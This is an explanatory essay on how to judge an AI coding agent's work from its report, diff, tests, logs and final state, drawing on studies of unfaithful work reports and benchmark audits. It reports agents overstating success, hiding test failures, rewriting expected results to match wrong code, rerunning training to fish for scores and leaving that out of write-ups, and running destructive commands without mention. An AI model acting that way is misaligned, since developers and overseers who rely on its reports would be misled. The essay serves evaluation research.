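# Judging an AI agent's work from separate evidence: its own report, the test results and the diff

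## What does an AI agent leave behind for a judge to examine?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent edits files, runs commands, reads the output and, when it stops, writes a message about what it did. Somebody must then decide whether the work is right. Developers rarely follow the individual steps, so whoever judges the work usually relies on what remains afterwards: the agent's account, the changed lines, test results, a log of its actions and the system it worked on.

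The *builder* is the agent whose work is being judged. The *judge* is the person or model that examines the evidence and gives a verdict. An *automated grader* is a program that runs fixed checks, usually tests, and returns pass or fail.

### How a coding agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

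An agent fixing a bug might search the code, open three files, edit two, write a test, run it, see it fail, edit again, see it pass, and close with a sentence or two. The main product is often the code on the developer's machine, as Bolin notes, but every turn also ends with a message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model generates that message the same way it generates all its other text, and no step of the basic loop compares it with the files. When a long task's conversation outgrows a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, so the model may write its closing message from a condensed history of its own work.

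### Five kinds of evidence

The *work report* is the builder's own account of what it did, checked and achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) treats each checkable statement in a report as a separate claim, which is useful because one report often mixes true claims with false ones.

The *diff* is the set of lines that the builder added, removed or changed. Version-control software computes it by comparing the files before and after the builder's work. A diff that someone offers as a solution is also called a patch.

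*Test results* come from small programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the outcome with an expected answer. A *self-written test* is one that the builder wrote or chose for its own work. A *hidden test* is one that somebody else wrote and that the builder can't see or change. Many tests fall between the two, because a human colleague wrote them years ago but they are in the same folder as the code, where the builder can edit them. A test result applies only to the version of the code that was tested. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

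The *action log*, often called a trajectory or transcript, records the builder's messages, commands and command outputs in order. The *final state* is the condition of the files, database or running service after the builder finishes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of the transcript, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

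| Evidence | Who produces it | What the builder could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Work report | The builder | All of it |
| Diff | Version-control software, from the builder's edits | The code, but not the comparison |
| Self-written test results | A test runner, using inputs and expected answers that the builder chose | The code, the tests and often the runner's settings |
| Hidden test results | A test runner outside the builder's reach | Only the code under test |
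| Action log | The software around the model | Its own messages and its choice of commands; past entries only if the log is within its reach |
| Final state | The builder's actions; the judge or a script takes the reading | The system itself, including the spot where the judge will look |

The table includes the runner's settings because they can determine which automated checks run on a proposed change. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, the files that do this are in one particular folder of a project. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells people who review the work of Copilot, its coding agent, to be especially alert to edits in that folder.

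*Self-grading* is any arrangement in which the verdict rests on evidence that the builder produced or could alter, even if someone else issues the verdict. A developer who accepts the work after reading the builder's closing message is relying on self-grading, and so is a company whose automated grader runs only the tests that the builder wrote. The term doesn't imply dishonesty. The builder also produces the diff and the final state of the system, but these are the work being judged, so examining them is self-grading only when the builder also controls the measurement, for example by choosing which page of an application the judge sees. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction between feedback that an agent system can rewrite, such as tests, and feedback that it cannot, such as a human reviewer's comments or what happens once customers use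 the product.

### What a test verdict means, and two ways it can be wrong

Automated graders for coding agents mostly follow a design that SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, made standard. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project and includes the change human developers made to fix it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes each problem's two sets of hidden tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The agent sees only the bug report and the code, and it solves the problem only if every test in both sets passes.

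Both sets of tests are needed. The pass-to-pass tests would all pass even if the builder changed nothing, and the fail-to-pass tests could pass even if the builder fixed the bug by removing a feature that other people need.

When OpenAI introduced a human-checked version of the benchmark in 2024, it explained that passing the first set of tests means the edit solves the issue. This is true only to the extent that the tests cover the issue, and a verdict based on them can be wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* is a verdict that passes incorrect work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a later benchmark, describes tests that cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes can pass. A *false rejection* is a verdict that fails correct work. In one SWE-bench problem, the builder has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The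 hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution without a function of that name fails before the tests check its behaviour.

A judge can reject right patches or accept wrong ones, and the measured error rate depends on the denominator. If 80 of 100 patches are right, and a judge accepts 75 of those and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, the false rejection rate is 5 out of 80, about 6%, and the false acceptance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. But only 5 of the 80 patches the judge accepted are wrong, which is also about 6%. This last figure depends on how good the builder is, so the same judge would look much worse with a weaker builder. A judge that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of zero, so either rate is of little use without the other.

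### The query limit that changed nothing

Yang and colleagues found an example of these differences in real conversations between developers and agents. A service returned at most 100 search results to a web page by default. The agent raised the default to 20,000 and promised that, once the user had reloaded the page and repeated the search, it would "see all" findings rated high or critical.

The service uses its default page size only when a request doesn't specify one. The page's ordinary search and its refresh both sent `pageSize=100`, so changing the default didn't affect either.

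A judge with only the work report would have read a true claim (the limit is higher) and a false one (the user will now see everything), both in the same confident tone. Only someone who already knew how the page called the service could have caught the error.

The diff would have confirmed the agent's true claim, that it had replaced the old limit of 100 with 20,000. But the agent's fix bypassed the deciding line, `pageSize=100`, and a diff contains only changed lines and at most a few neighbouring ones. To find that line, a reviewer would have had to look outside the diff for other code that calls this service.

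Yang and colleagues mention no unit test, meaning a test of one component in isolation, but a builder could easily have written one that fills a test database with 500 findings, calls the service without giving a limit, and expects 500 back. This test would fail before the edit and pass after it, so it would have the form of a proper fail-to-pass test. A test that sent the request as the page sends it would still have failed after the edit, but whoever wrote it would have had to question the builder's assumption about that request.

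A judge could have used the action log to check whether the agent looked for callers of the service or loaded the page before it made its promise. If it did neither, the promise might still have been true, but the agent had no grounds for it.

That leaves the running page. A judge who refreshes it and counts 100 rows has the answer in a few seconds, but only if the database holds more than 100 matching findings. If it held only 60, the page would have listed all of them before and after the edit, and the judge would have seen nothing wrong.

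So the report, the diff and the imagined unit test would all have agreed, and a judge who relied on them would have wrongly accepted the work. They would have agreed because all three depend on the same assumption about how the page calls the service. Pieces of evidence count separately only to the extent that they are independent.

### Authors and testers

Software engineers were wary of programmers checking their own work long before there were AI agents. Royce's 1970 paper, *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, advised managers to give much of the testing to specialists who had not designed the program. He based his advice on nine years of work, mostly on software for spacecraft missions. He also recommended that a second person read all the code for slips such as a dropped minus sign. Royce expected the objection that only the designer understands the program well enough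 to test it, and answered that this would only mean the designer had documented it badly.

Six years later, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a formal procedure used at IBM for having other people read a programmer's code. A small team went through the code in meetings, with separate roles for the designer, the coder, the tester and a moderator, who preferably came from an unrelated project. The author took part, but if one person had designed, coded and tested the program, other programmers had to take the roles of coder and tester. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one program of 4,439 statements caught 82% of all the errors found in it up to the end of its first six months in use. That result comes from a single program by two programmers, so it doesn't establish how well inspections usually work.

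It helps to have a second person test the code. *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, 2012) says that programmers do not really want to find errors in their own code. Even a programmer who wants to find errors, but has misunderstood the requirements, will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests, which will then confirm it.

Developers and checkers were separated further for software that can kill people, in a practice called *independent verification and validation* (IV&V). Verification means checking whether the software matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes three ways a checking team can be independent of the developers. It can have its own people and tools, its own management, and its own budget.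 NASA's *IV&V Overview* still uses these three criteria. For the Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one laboratory write the software and another check it. The Council's committee considered "embedded" teams, which work beside the developers and report to the same managers, barely independent. But the Air Force had found that the further a checking team was from the daily work, the later its findings arrived.

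Ordinary software companies adopted a lighter process, code review. A developer submits a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a diff into the shared code, and a colleague has to approve it.

When an agent works alone, one model reads the request, writes the code, picks the tests, interprets the results and writes the report. This is less separation than in an embedded team, where the checkers were at least different people. Myers's second reason applies in full, because it doesn't depend on the model's motives. In the query-limit case, the agent misjudged how the page worked, and a test by the same agent would most likely have repeated the mistake.

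On GitHub, a developer who receives finished work from Copilot cannot give it a required approval; another reviewer must. But since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an approval from Copilot's review tool count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). They can restrict this to certain files. The option is off by default, and any later change to the code cancels the approval.

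Other systems divide the work among several agents. In NS2, built by Gorinova and colleagues, some agents write code while others review it, assess the tests and try out the result. This division of roles resembles the separation that Royce and Fagan wanted, but the agents also write and maintain the style rules and scoring criteria that constrain their work, so much of the checking is still self-grading by the definition above.

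## How reliable is the agent's own report?

The work report is the quickest evidence to read. Yang and colleagues examined how such reports go wrong in SWE-chat, the collection of developers' conversations with coding agents that included the query-limit case. In another conversation, an agent had to update a pull request that conflicted with other changes to the project. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The developer then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts.

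The pull request came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project, but the agent had pushed its work to a new branch of the main repository. It discovered this only after the developer objected, and its first attempt to fix the mistake didn't reach the fork either. The merge and push had happened and the tests had passed, but the pull request hadn't changed.

### The mistakes that developers caught

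Yang and colleagues collected such cases from 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if the developer had challenged the agent's claim and the agent had then conceded, which left 395 claims. They could tell from the records exactly what was wrong with 339 of these, and sorted those into four categories with eleven subtypes. Some claims fall under more than one heading.

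Overstated task success is the largest category, with 235 claims (69.3%). In 110 of them, the agent claimed to have finished everything when a required part was missing. One agent, working on a dropdown for choosing domains, changed a form, built the program successfully and reported "All changes are in place," but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. In 71 claims, including the one about the query limit, the promised behaviour failed under some condition. In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final effect. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next try.

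In 45 claims (13.3%), agents misreported what they had observed. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and announced "All clean", but the checker can print that line even when it has found errors. In 42 claims (12.4%), the agent gave a faulty technical explanation. Most of these were guesses about a cause that the agent presented as established. In the remaining category, with 28 claims (8.3%), agents credited real evidence to the wrong thing. For example, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health result belonged to the previous version.

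These shares cover only mistakes that a developer noticed and an agent admitted. Developers notice a feature that still doesn't work more easily than a wrong explanation of why it now works, so overstated success may well be a smaller share of all false claims than of these.

Dealing with one of these false claims took a median of three further messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time. The means are higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took much longer, and a tenth of all cases took more than half an hour. These times exclude the gap between an agent's output and the developer's next message, so they leave out any time the developer spent checking. A language model labelled 40% of the developers' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, against 18% of messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely about the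 broken software and would have arisen even if the report had been accurate.

### How common false claims are

To get an estimate that didn't depend on complaints, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. After they removed messages that weren't work reports or that they couldn't classify, 435 remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and log before it, and a second checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something definite that went beyond the records. They didn't call a claim unfaithful merely because there was no test for it.

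By this rule, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 had exactly one and 57 had three or more.

It is hard to tell whether the sample makes agents' reports look more or less faithful than they usually are. SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers agreed to have their sessions logged, so it represents early adopters and contains no private company code. Sessions whose output the developer threw away may have left no log, which would hide some of the worst ones. Claims that the records couldn't settle don't count as unfaithful, which also lowers the figure. Yang and colleagues say the 37% describes only these 435 reports and decline to extend it even to the rest of SWE-chat.

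### Checking a report claim by claim

A developer could repeat the researchers' comparison by hand, but few would do it for every report. Yang and colleagues therefore built FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives only the complete report and the log up to that point. It picks out each checkable claim, searches the log for relevant records, and returns a verdict with the passages it relied on. The four categories guide the search. For a test result, the detector checks which version the test ran on. For a claim of completion, it checks whether the work covered everything requested.

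The baseline for comparison was the same model with the same material and one question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | Recall: share of unfaithful claims that it flagged | Precision: share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% |
| Baseline | 59.71% | 78.75% |

The published rates imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims in this comparison, or one in five, were unfaithful. By the same calculation, FaithDetector missed about 63 of these and raised 42 false alarms. The baseline, a strong model that could search the whole log but had no procedure for doing so, missed about 195, or four in ten, and raised 78 false alarms. For example, it missed a claim that a list had "infinite scroll", although the code fetched the next page only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. The experiment can't show whether FaithDetector gained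 more from the categories or from checking the claims one at a time.

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms come from requiring too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that installing a project's packages had generated a certain file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded, and installation normally creates this file. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards. The accuracy figures also depend on the researchers' own annotations, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector.

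### Why other studies report such different rates

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured *false success*, in which an agent says a task is complete but the state of the system shows otherwise. Some of the data came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Advani used lists of fixed phrases to sort the closing messages of failed tau2-bench runs into false successes, honest failures (such as "I'm unable to apply that override") and unclear cases. The rest of the data came from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated personal apps and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so there was no wording to interpret.

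Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents requests taken from the histories of real Python projects and graded each submission with hidden tests. They then checked what the agents' own last tests had shown for 300 submissions that failed the hidden tests. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 14 combinations of model and surrounding software on small coding tasks, each offering a shortcut that looked like finished work. *AgentSWE* includes an audit of 61 final reports, each compared with the builder's own log, files and feedback.

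| Source | What counts as a false report | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A report with at least one claim that contradicts the records or goes beyond them | 162 of 435 reports (37%) |
| *AgentSWE* | A final report that the builder's own records contradict | 9 of 61 reports (15%) |
| Cuadron and Gupta | A failed request submitted as complete while the agent's last test output still showed the failure | At least 43 of 300 failed requests (14%) |
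| Parikh | The agent takes the shortcut and reports the job as done | None in 12 runs for most combinations |
| Advani, tau2-bench | The closing message of a failed run announces success | 616 of 1,730 failed runs (36%) |
| Advani, AppWorld | The agent records "success" after a failed run | 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status (76%) |

The near agreement between the first and fifth rows is a coincidence. Advani divides the 616 false successes by the number of failed runs. They make up only 6% of all 9,876 runs, because most runs succeeded. A developer who has just read "your refund has been processed" would want a third figure, the share of such announcements that are false. It can't be calculated from Advani's data, because Advani sorted only failed runs by phrase. Yang and colleagues count whole reports that contain at least one false claim, which is more likely in a long report.

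Studies differ in which reports they fault, as well as in their denominators. The *AgentSWE* audit faults a report only if the builder's own records contradict it, so honest misjudgments aren't counted. In the tasks that required building an agent from scratch, 23 final reports claimed completion, and the records contradicted six of them. Yet only three of the 50 agents built in those tasks scored above 50 out of 100 on the hidden cases, so at least 20 of the 23 agents reported as complete scored 50 or lower. In four of the six contradicted reports, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, one round after the grader had given both practice cases 5 points out of 100.

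How often an agent falsely reports success also depends on the task. In tau2-bench, false successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but 3% in the telephone company tasks, where the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether the repair worked. Advani suggests that this independent check may reduce false successes, though a single domain can't prove it. Parikh's low rates come from small repositories with one-line instructions, where an agent has less to overlook than in a real project.

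Models also differ widely. In tau2-bench, false successes made up 13% to 79% of failures, depending on the model family. The AppWorld runs used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so the 76% is weak evidence about current agents. The software an agent runs in also makes a difference. Parikh also had users insist on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's own coding tool and in all six in OpenCode. These counts are small, and an agent that never takes the shortcut in 12 runs could still have a true rate of about 20%.

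### What a report leaves out

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with a human-devised method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's achieved no improvement.

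The write-ups made the work look better than it was. When their methods didn't work, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sooner or later produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the trained model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both models described the new mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were useless, already known, or both.

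FaithDetector compares claims with records, so it has little to flag when a report simply omits something. To find omissions, a judge would have to start from the log and ask which events a reader needed to know about. Parikh did a check of this kind, counting runs in which the agent executed a destructive command without mentioning it, claimed that tests had passed without running them, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Google's coding tool, Gemini CLI, did one of these things in five of 18 runs, Claude Code did so in two, and most of the other combinations never did. In one report in the *AgentSWE* audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four tasks on which its delivered version had become worse. It also wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, when one of them had scored 36 and 22.

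### Does an admission of failure deserve more trust?

If agents tend to overstate their success, an agent that reports failure would seem more believable than one that reports success. The *AgentSWE* audit supports this. Of its 61 reports, 40 claimed completion, and the records contradicted nine of them. The other 21 admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none. If the nine contradictions had been distributed at random across the 61 reports, the chance of all nine falling among the completion claims would have been less than 2%. But the sample is small, and finding no contradictions in 21 admissions is still compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to about 13%.

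Part of the difference comes from how hard the tasks were. Very few of the delivered agents worked well, so a builder that called its work incomplete would almost always be right. On easy tasks, an agent that always said this would usually be wrong. A fair comparison would need to include how often agents report failure after succeeding, which none of these studies measures.

Regardless of difficulty, a report of success is easier to get wrong than a report of failure. "Everything works" is false if any part fails, including parts the agent never tried, whereas "The export doesn't work yet" requires only one failure, which the agent has usually just seen.

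Claims of success, meanwhile, carried almost no information in the data of Cuadron and Gupta. They compared the 300 failed submissions with 300 that had passed the hidden tests, drawn in equal numbers from five models. The agent had claimed success without a hedge in 79.3% of the failed submissions and in 69.7% of the accepted ones. Suppose a builder gets nine requests in ten right. With these rates, a reader who sees a claim of success should lower the estimate from 90% to 89%. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from Fable 5, which claimed success in 65% of its failures and 27% of its accepted submissions. For Kimi K3 the figures were 97% and 98%, so its claims made no difference either way. (How well the agents' own tests predict success is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

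The same study shows that agents don't always report the test failures they see. In the 43 failed requests in the table, the agent's own output last showed a failure for a test that the hidden grader later marked as failed too. The agent still submitted the request as complete. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

An agent's admission of failure is better evidence that something failed than of why it failed. In one SWE-chat case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to find out why a tool's closing message was missing. It said the tool doesn't print the message in dry-run mode, which only simulates the changes. The user then produced output from a dry run that included the message.

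Believing a false admission of a problem usually leads to an unnecessary second look, while believing a false claim of success can put broken code into the product. It is therefore reasonable for a reviewer to act on an admission immediately but check a claim of success first. This holds only as long as agents have no reason to hedge everything, and training that rewarded admissions for their own sake could give them one.

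### What a report is still good for

Four out of five claims in the SWE-chat sample were faithful, so a report is a reasonable guide to the work but poor proof of it. It also shows what the agent believed it was doing, which the diff and the tests may not. In one SWE-chat case, the user wanted the reason for an error to appear on a card for choosing a model. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page and reported that the reason would now appear on the card. Someone who read only the diff might have thought the edit was sensible. A reviewer who also read the report could check whether the edited file draws that card, and would find that it doesn't.

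Known gaps are the most useful part of the report because they show a reviewer where to start. A claim of success can also help if the reviewer checks it against a particular record. For "all clean", that record is the checker's full output, and for "deployed and healthy", it is the version number beside the health result. Yang and colleagues recommend looking hardest at the claims that decide what people will merge, deploy or build on. They found a wrong file count that did no harm to the comparison it appeared in. An agent's statement that a fix was "already on that PR" was riskier. The agent had written the fix over an hour after the pull request was merged, so a team relying on the statement could have released without it.

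Yang and colleagues also propose that agents attach evidence to each important claim: the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unchecked. The agent with the plugin could have reported its 19-millisecond test with the mock client and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The user would then have known that the next launch would be the first real test. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether reports in this form help developers make better decisions.

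## What does a passing test suite establish?

The agent that announced a working plugin had a passing test to support its claim, but the plugin still hung. A test result is stronger evidence than a statement in the agent's report because a program produces it and anyone can rerun that program. But a pass establishes only that one version of the code, in one environment, gave the answer the test's author expected for one input. How much more a judge can conclude depends on who chose the inputs and expected answers, and who ran the test.

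### Tests that the builder wrote

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own test results with the results of hidden tests. It took 73 features from the histories of open-source projects and divided each into 2 to 10 stages. For one feature, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and then support for uploaded files. Ten agents worked through the features. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never learned the results, and each kept extending its own earlier code whether or not it had passed.

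The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. The table gives the share of stages that then passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

| | All stages | Stages that ended on a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a stage that had passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a stage that had failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A judge who learns that the agent's own test passed should raise the estimate by one or two percentage points. Learning that the previous stage was right should raise it by about 20 points, from 50.4% to 70.2%, and learning that the stage was wrong should lower it by about 28, to 22.6%.

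The self-tests were weak evidence of correctness because most stages passed them, whether the work was right or wrong. The published rates imply that about 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the incorrect ones ended on a passing self-test. An agent typically runs its test, edits the code and runs the test again until it passes, so a pass mostly shows that the agent has reached its stopping point. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, 68.6% of stages were correct after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one. Three language models labelled the agents' last test results, and a human check agreed with 163 of 179 labels, so labelling errors may hide a little of the true difference but are unlikely to hide a large one.

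Self-tests were least reliable after a failed stage because the agent's new tests rarely rechecked earlier requirements. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the later failures.

### Failing tests that agents explain away

In 367 stages, the agent stopped even though its last test run had failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), it said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. A simple way to check is to run the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage. Agents had done this for 23 of the 321 failures they dismissed (7.2%).

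Some of the other dismissals were probably right. Of the stages that ended on a failing self-test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, and an old project can easily contain a test that was failing before the agent started work. But from the second stage on, the starting code was partly the agent's own, so the agent could have caused a failure that was older than the current stage. Only a test run on the code from before the first stage could have ruled that out.

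### The right requirement with the wrong answer

A test can cover the right requirement and still expect the wrong result. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of £50 or more. The builder misreads this as "more than £50" and writes both the program and its test accordingly, so the test expects an order of exactly £50 to cost £50. The test covers the discount rule, including the boundary, where programmers most often make mistakes. But the faulty program passes it, and a correct program would fail. A reviewer who only checked that each requirement had a test would miss the error.

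Wang and colleagues measured how much it helps for an agent to check its work against the acceptance criteria in the specification. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every criterion. Of these stages, 54.9% passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% of the stages where the checks exercised only some criteria. Broad coverage helps, but almost half of the fully covered stages still failed the hidden tests.

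Many of those had inherited an error from an earlier stage. To exclude these, Wang and colleagues picked out 239 stages that didn't follow a failed stage, where the agent had checked every criterion and its last test had passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 54.4% of them, the agent had misread the specification or got the logic wrong, and in 24.3% it had missed a case or built only part of the feature. One of the researchers then sampled 60 such stages and checked where the agent could have found the first expected result that its code missed. In 34 stages the result was stated outright in a specification the agent had received, in 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 from the project's existing code. So the agents in this sample had the information they needed to write the right test.

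### How self-checks failed in engineering code

Finite element analysis divides a structure into many small pieces to calculate how it bends or vibrates. Errors in such programs are hard to see because a wrong program can run smoothly and print plausible numbers. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave coding agents 17 such analysis tasks. They then studied all 249 runs in which an agent submitted a program that failed an independent comparison with reference results.

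| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant conditions | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| The checks covered only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as confirmation that its formulas were right |
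| The tests and the code shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading in its code and its expected results |
| The agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after its last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula once its tests had passed |
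| The test tolerated too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error bigger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

One run can have several weaknesses, so the shares add up to more than 100%. They also describe only failures, and the study doesn't include correct programs for comparison, whose tests may have been equally thin. The labels involved a good deal of judgement. Three language models applied them and disagreed on at least one label in 145 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model settled those disagreements.

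A model that writes good code may not write good tests. Hamdi and colleagues also asked 15 models to write tests, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best programs, with 87.1% correct on the first attempt, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate on tests, at 82.6%.

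This suggested splitting the work, so in a further experiment one of these two models wrote the code and the other tested it. The tester wrote its tests from the task description and received a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. The tester kept its tests from one version to the next, and only it could approve a submission. In one run, Fable's first version matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra tried other loads and shapes, found failures and sent back written feedback. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

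Across 170 runs, with the models in either role, the tester approved 16 programs that were wrong. With Astra as coder, the estimated chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. Astra reached 68.8% and Fable 79.4% when each wrote the program alone in a single answer. But the pair could run and revise the code, and a model working alone could not, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from separating the roles. Running code helps even without a second model. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 32.9% correct programs to 65.9% when it could test and revise its own work, so a model's own tests can help it write a correct program even when they are poor evidence that the program is correct.

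### Hidden tests have faults of their own

The builder's misreading of the task doesn't affect a hidden test, but the test still depends on what its author had in mind. Most benchmarks for coding agents take their hidden tests from old pull requests. OpenAI points out that developers wrote those tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution to the same problem.

Benchmark designers have been slow to fix this problem. SWE-bench began with 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI then had 93 professional developers screen the problems for fair tests and clear descriptions, and published 500 of the approved problems as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later concluded that this set also had serious design faults and contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the problems or their solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench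 Pro, a successor with longer and more realistic tasks. When *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced that benchmark, the best models solved 23% of it but over 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the top score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks was 80.3%, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too.

An automated filter checked the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, investigator agents built on Codex examined each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each flagged task from the description, the tests and the original solution before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249,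 or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the true share is higher if the filter missed any broken tasks among the other 445. The two counts also aren't fully independent, because both reviews started from the same filter and the engineers could later consult its analysis.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, which lead to different wrong verdicts.

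| Fault | What happens | Usual wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a detail of the original solution that the description doesn't mention | False rejection |
| Underspecified description | The tests check a requirement that the builder couldn't reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |
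| Misleading description | The description points to different behaviour from what the tests require | False rejection of a builder that follows the description, and false acceptance of one that ignores it |

False rejections seem more common, but false acceptances are harder to find because an incomplete program that passes, unlike a correct one that fails, leaves no error message to investigate. Low coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review, the largest difference between the two.

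Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because the best model scored 80.3%. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%. Low-coverage tests probably explain part of this. A model can also pass an overly strict test if it gets the required detail right by luck, by following the project's conventions or by remembering the original fix.

A detailed specification prevents many false rejections. Wang and colleagues gave their agents a list of the names, parameters and error messages that the hidden tests would use. They also removed five candidate tasks whose tests required behaviour that no specification mentioned. In 228 stages, the hidden tests still didn't compile against an agent's code, often because a name was missing. About three quarters of the missing names in FeatureArc were in a specification that the agent had received, so rejecting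 those programs was correct. In the `get_annotation` failure in SWE-bench, by contrast, the task description never gave the required name.

Even sound hidden tests establish only what they cover. In FeatureArc, 273 runs passed the hidden tests for the last stage. When Wang and colleagues tested the complete feature on the same final code, 69 of those runs (25.3%) failed. Hidden tests also measure only behaviour, so project maintainers reject some patches that pass them all.

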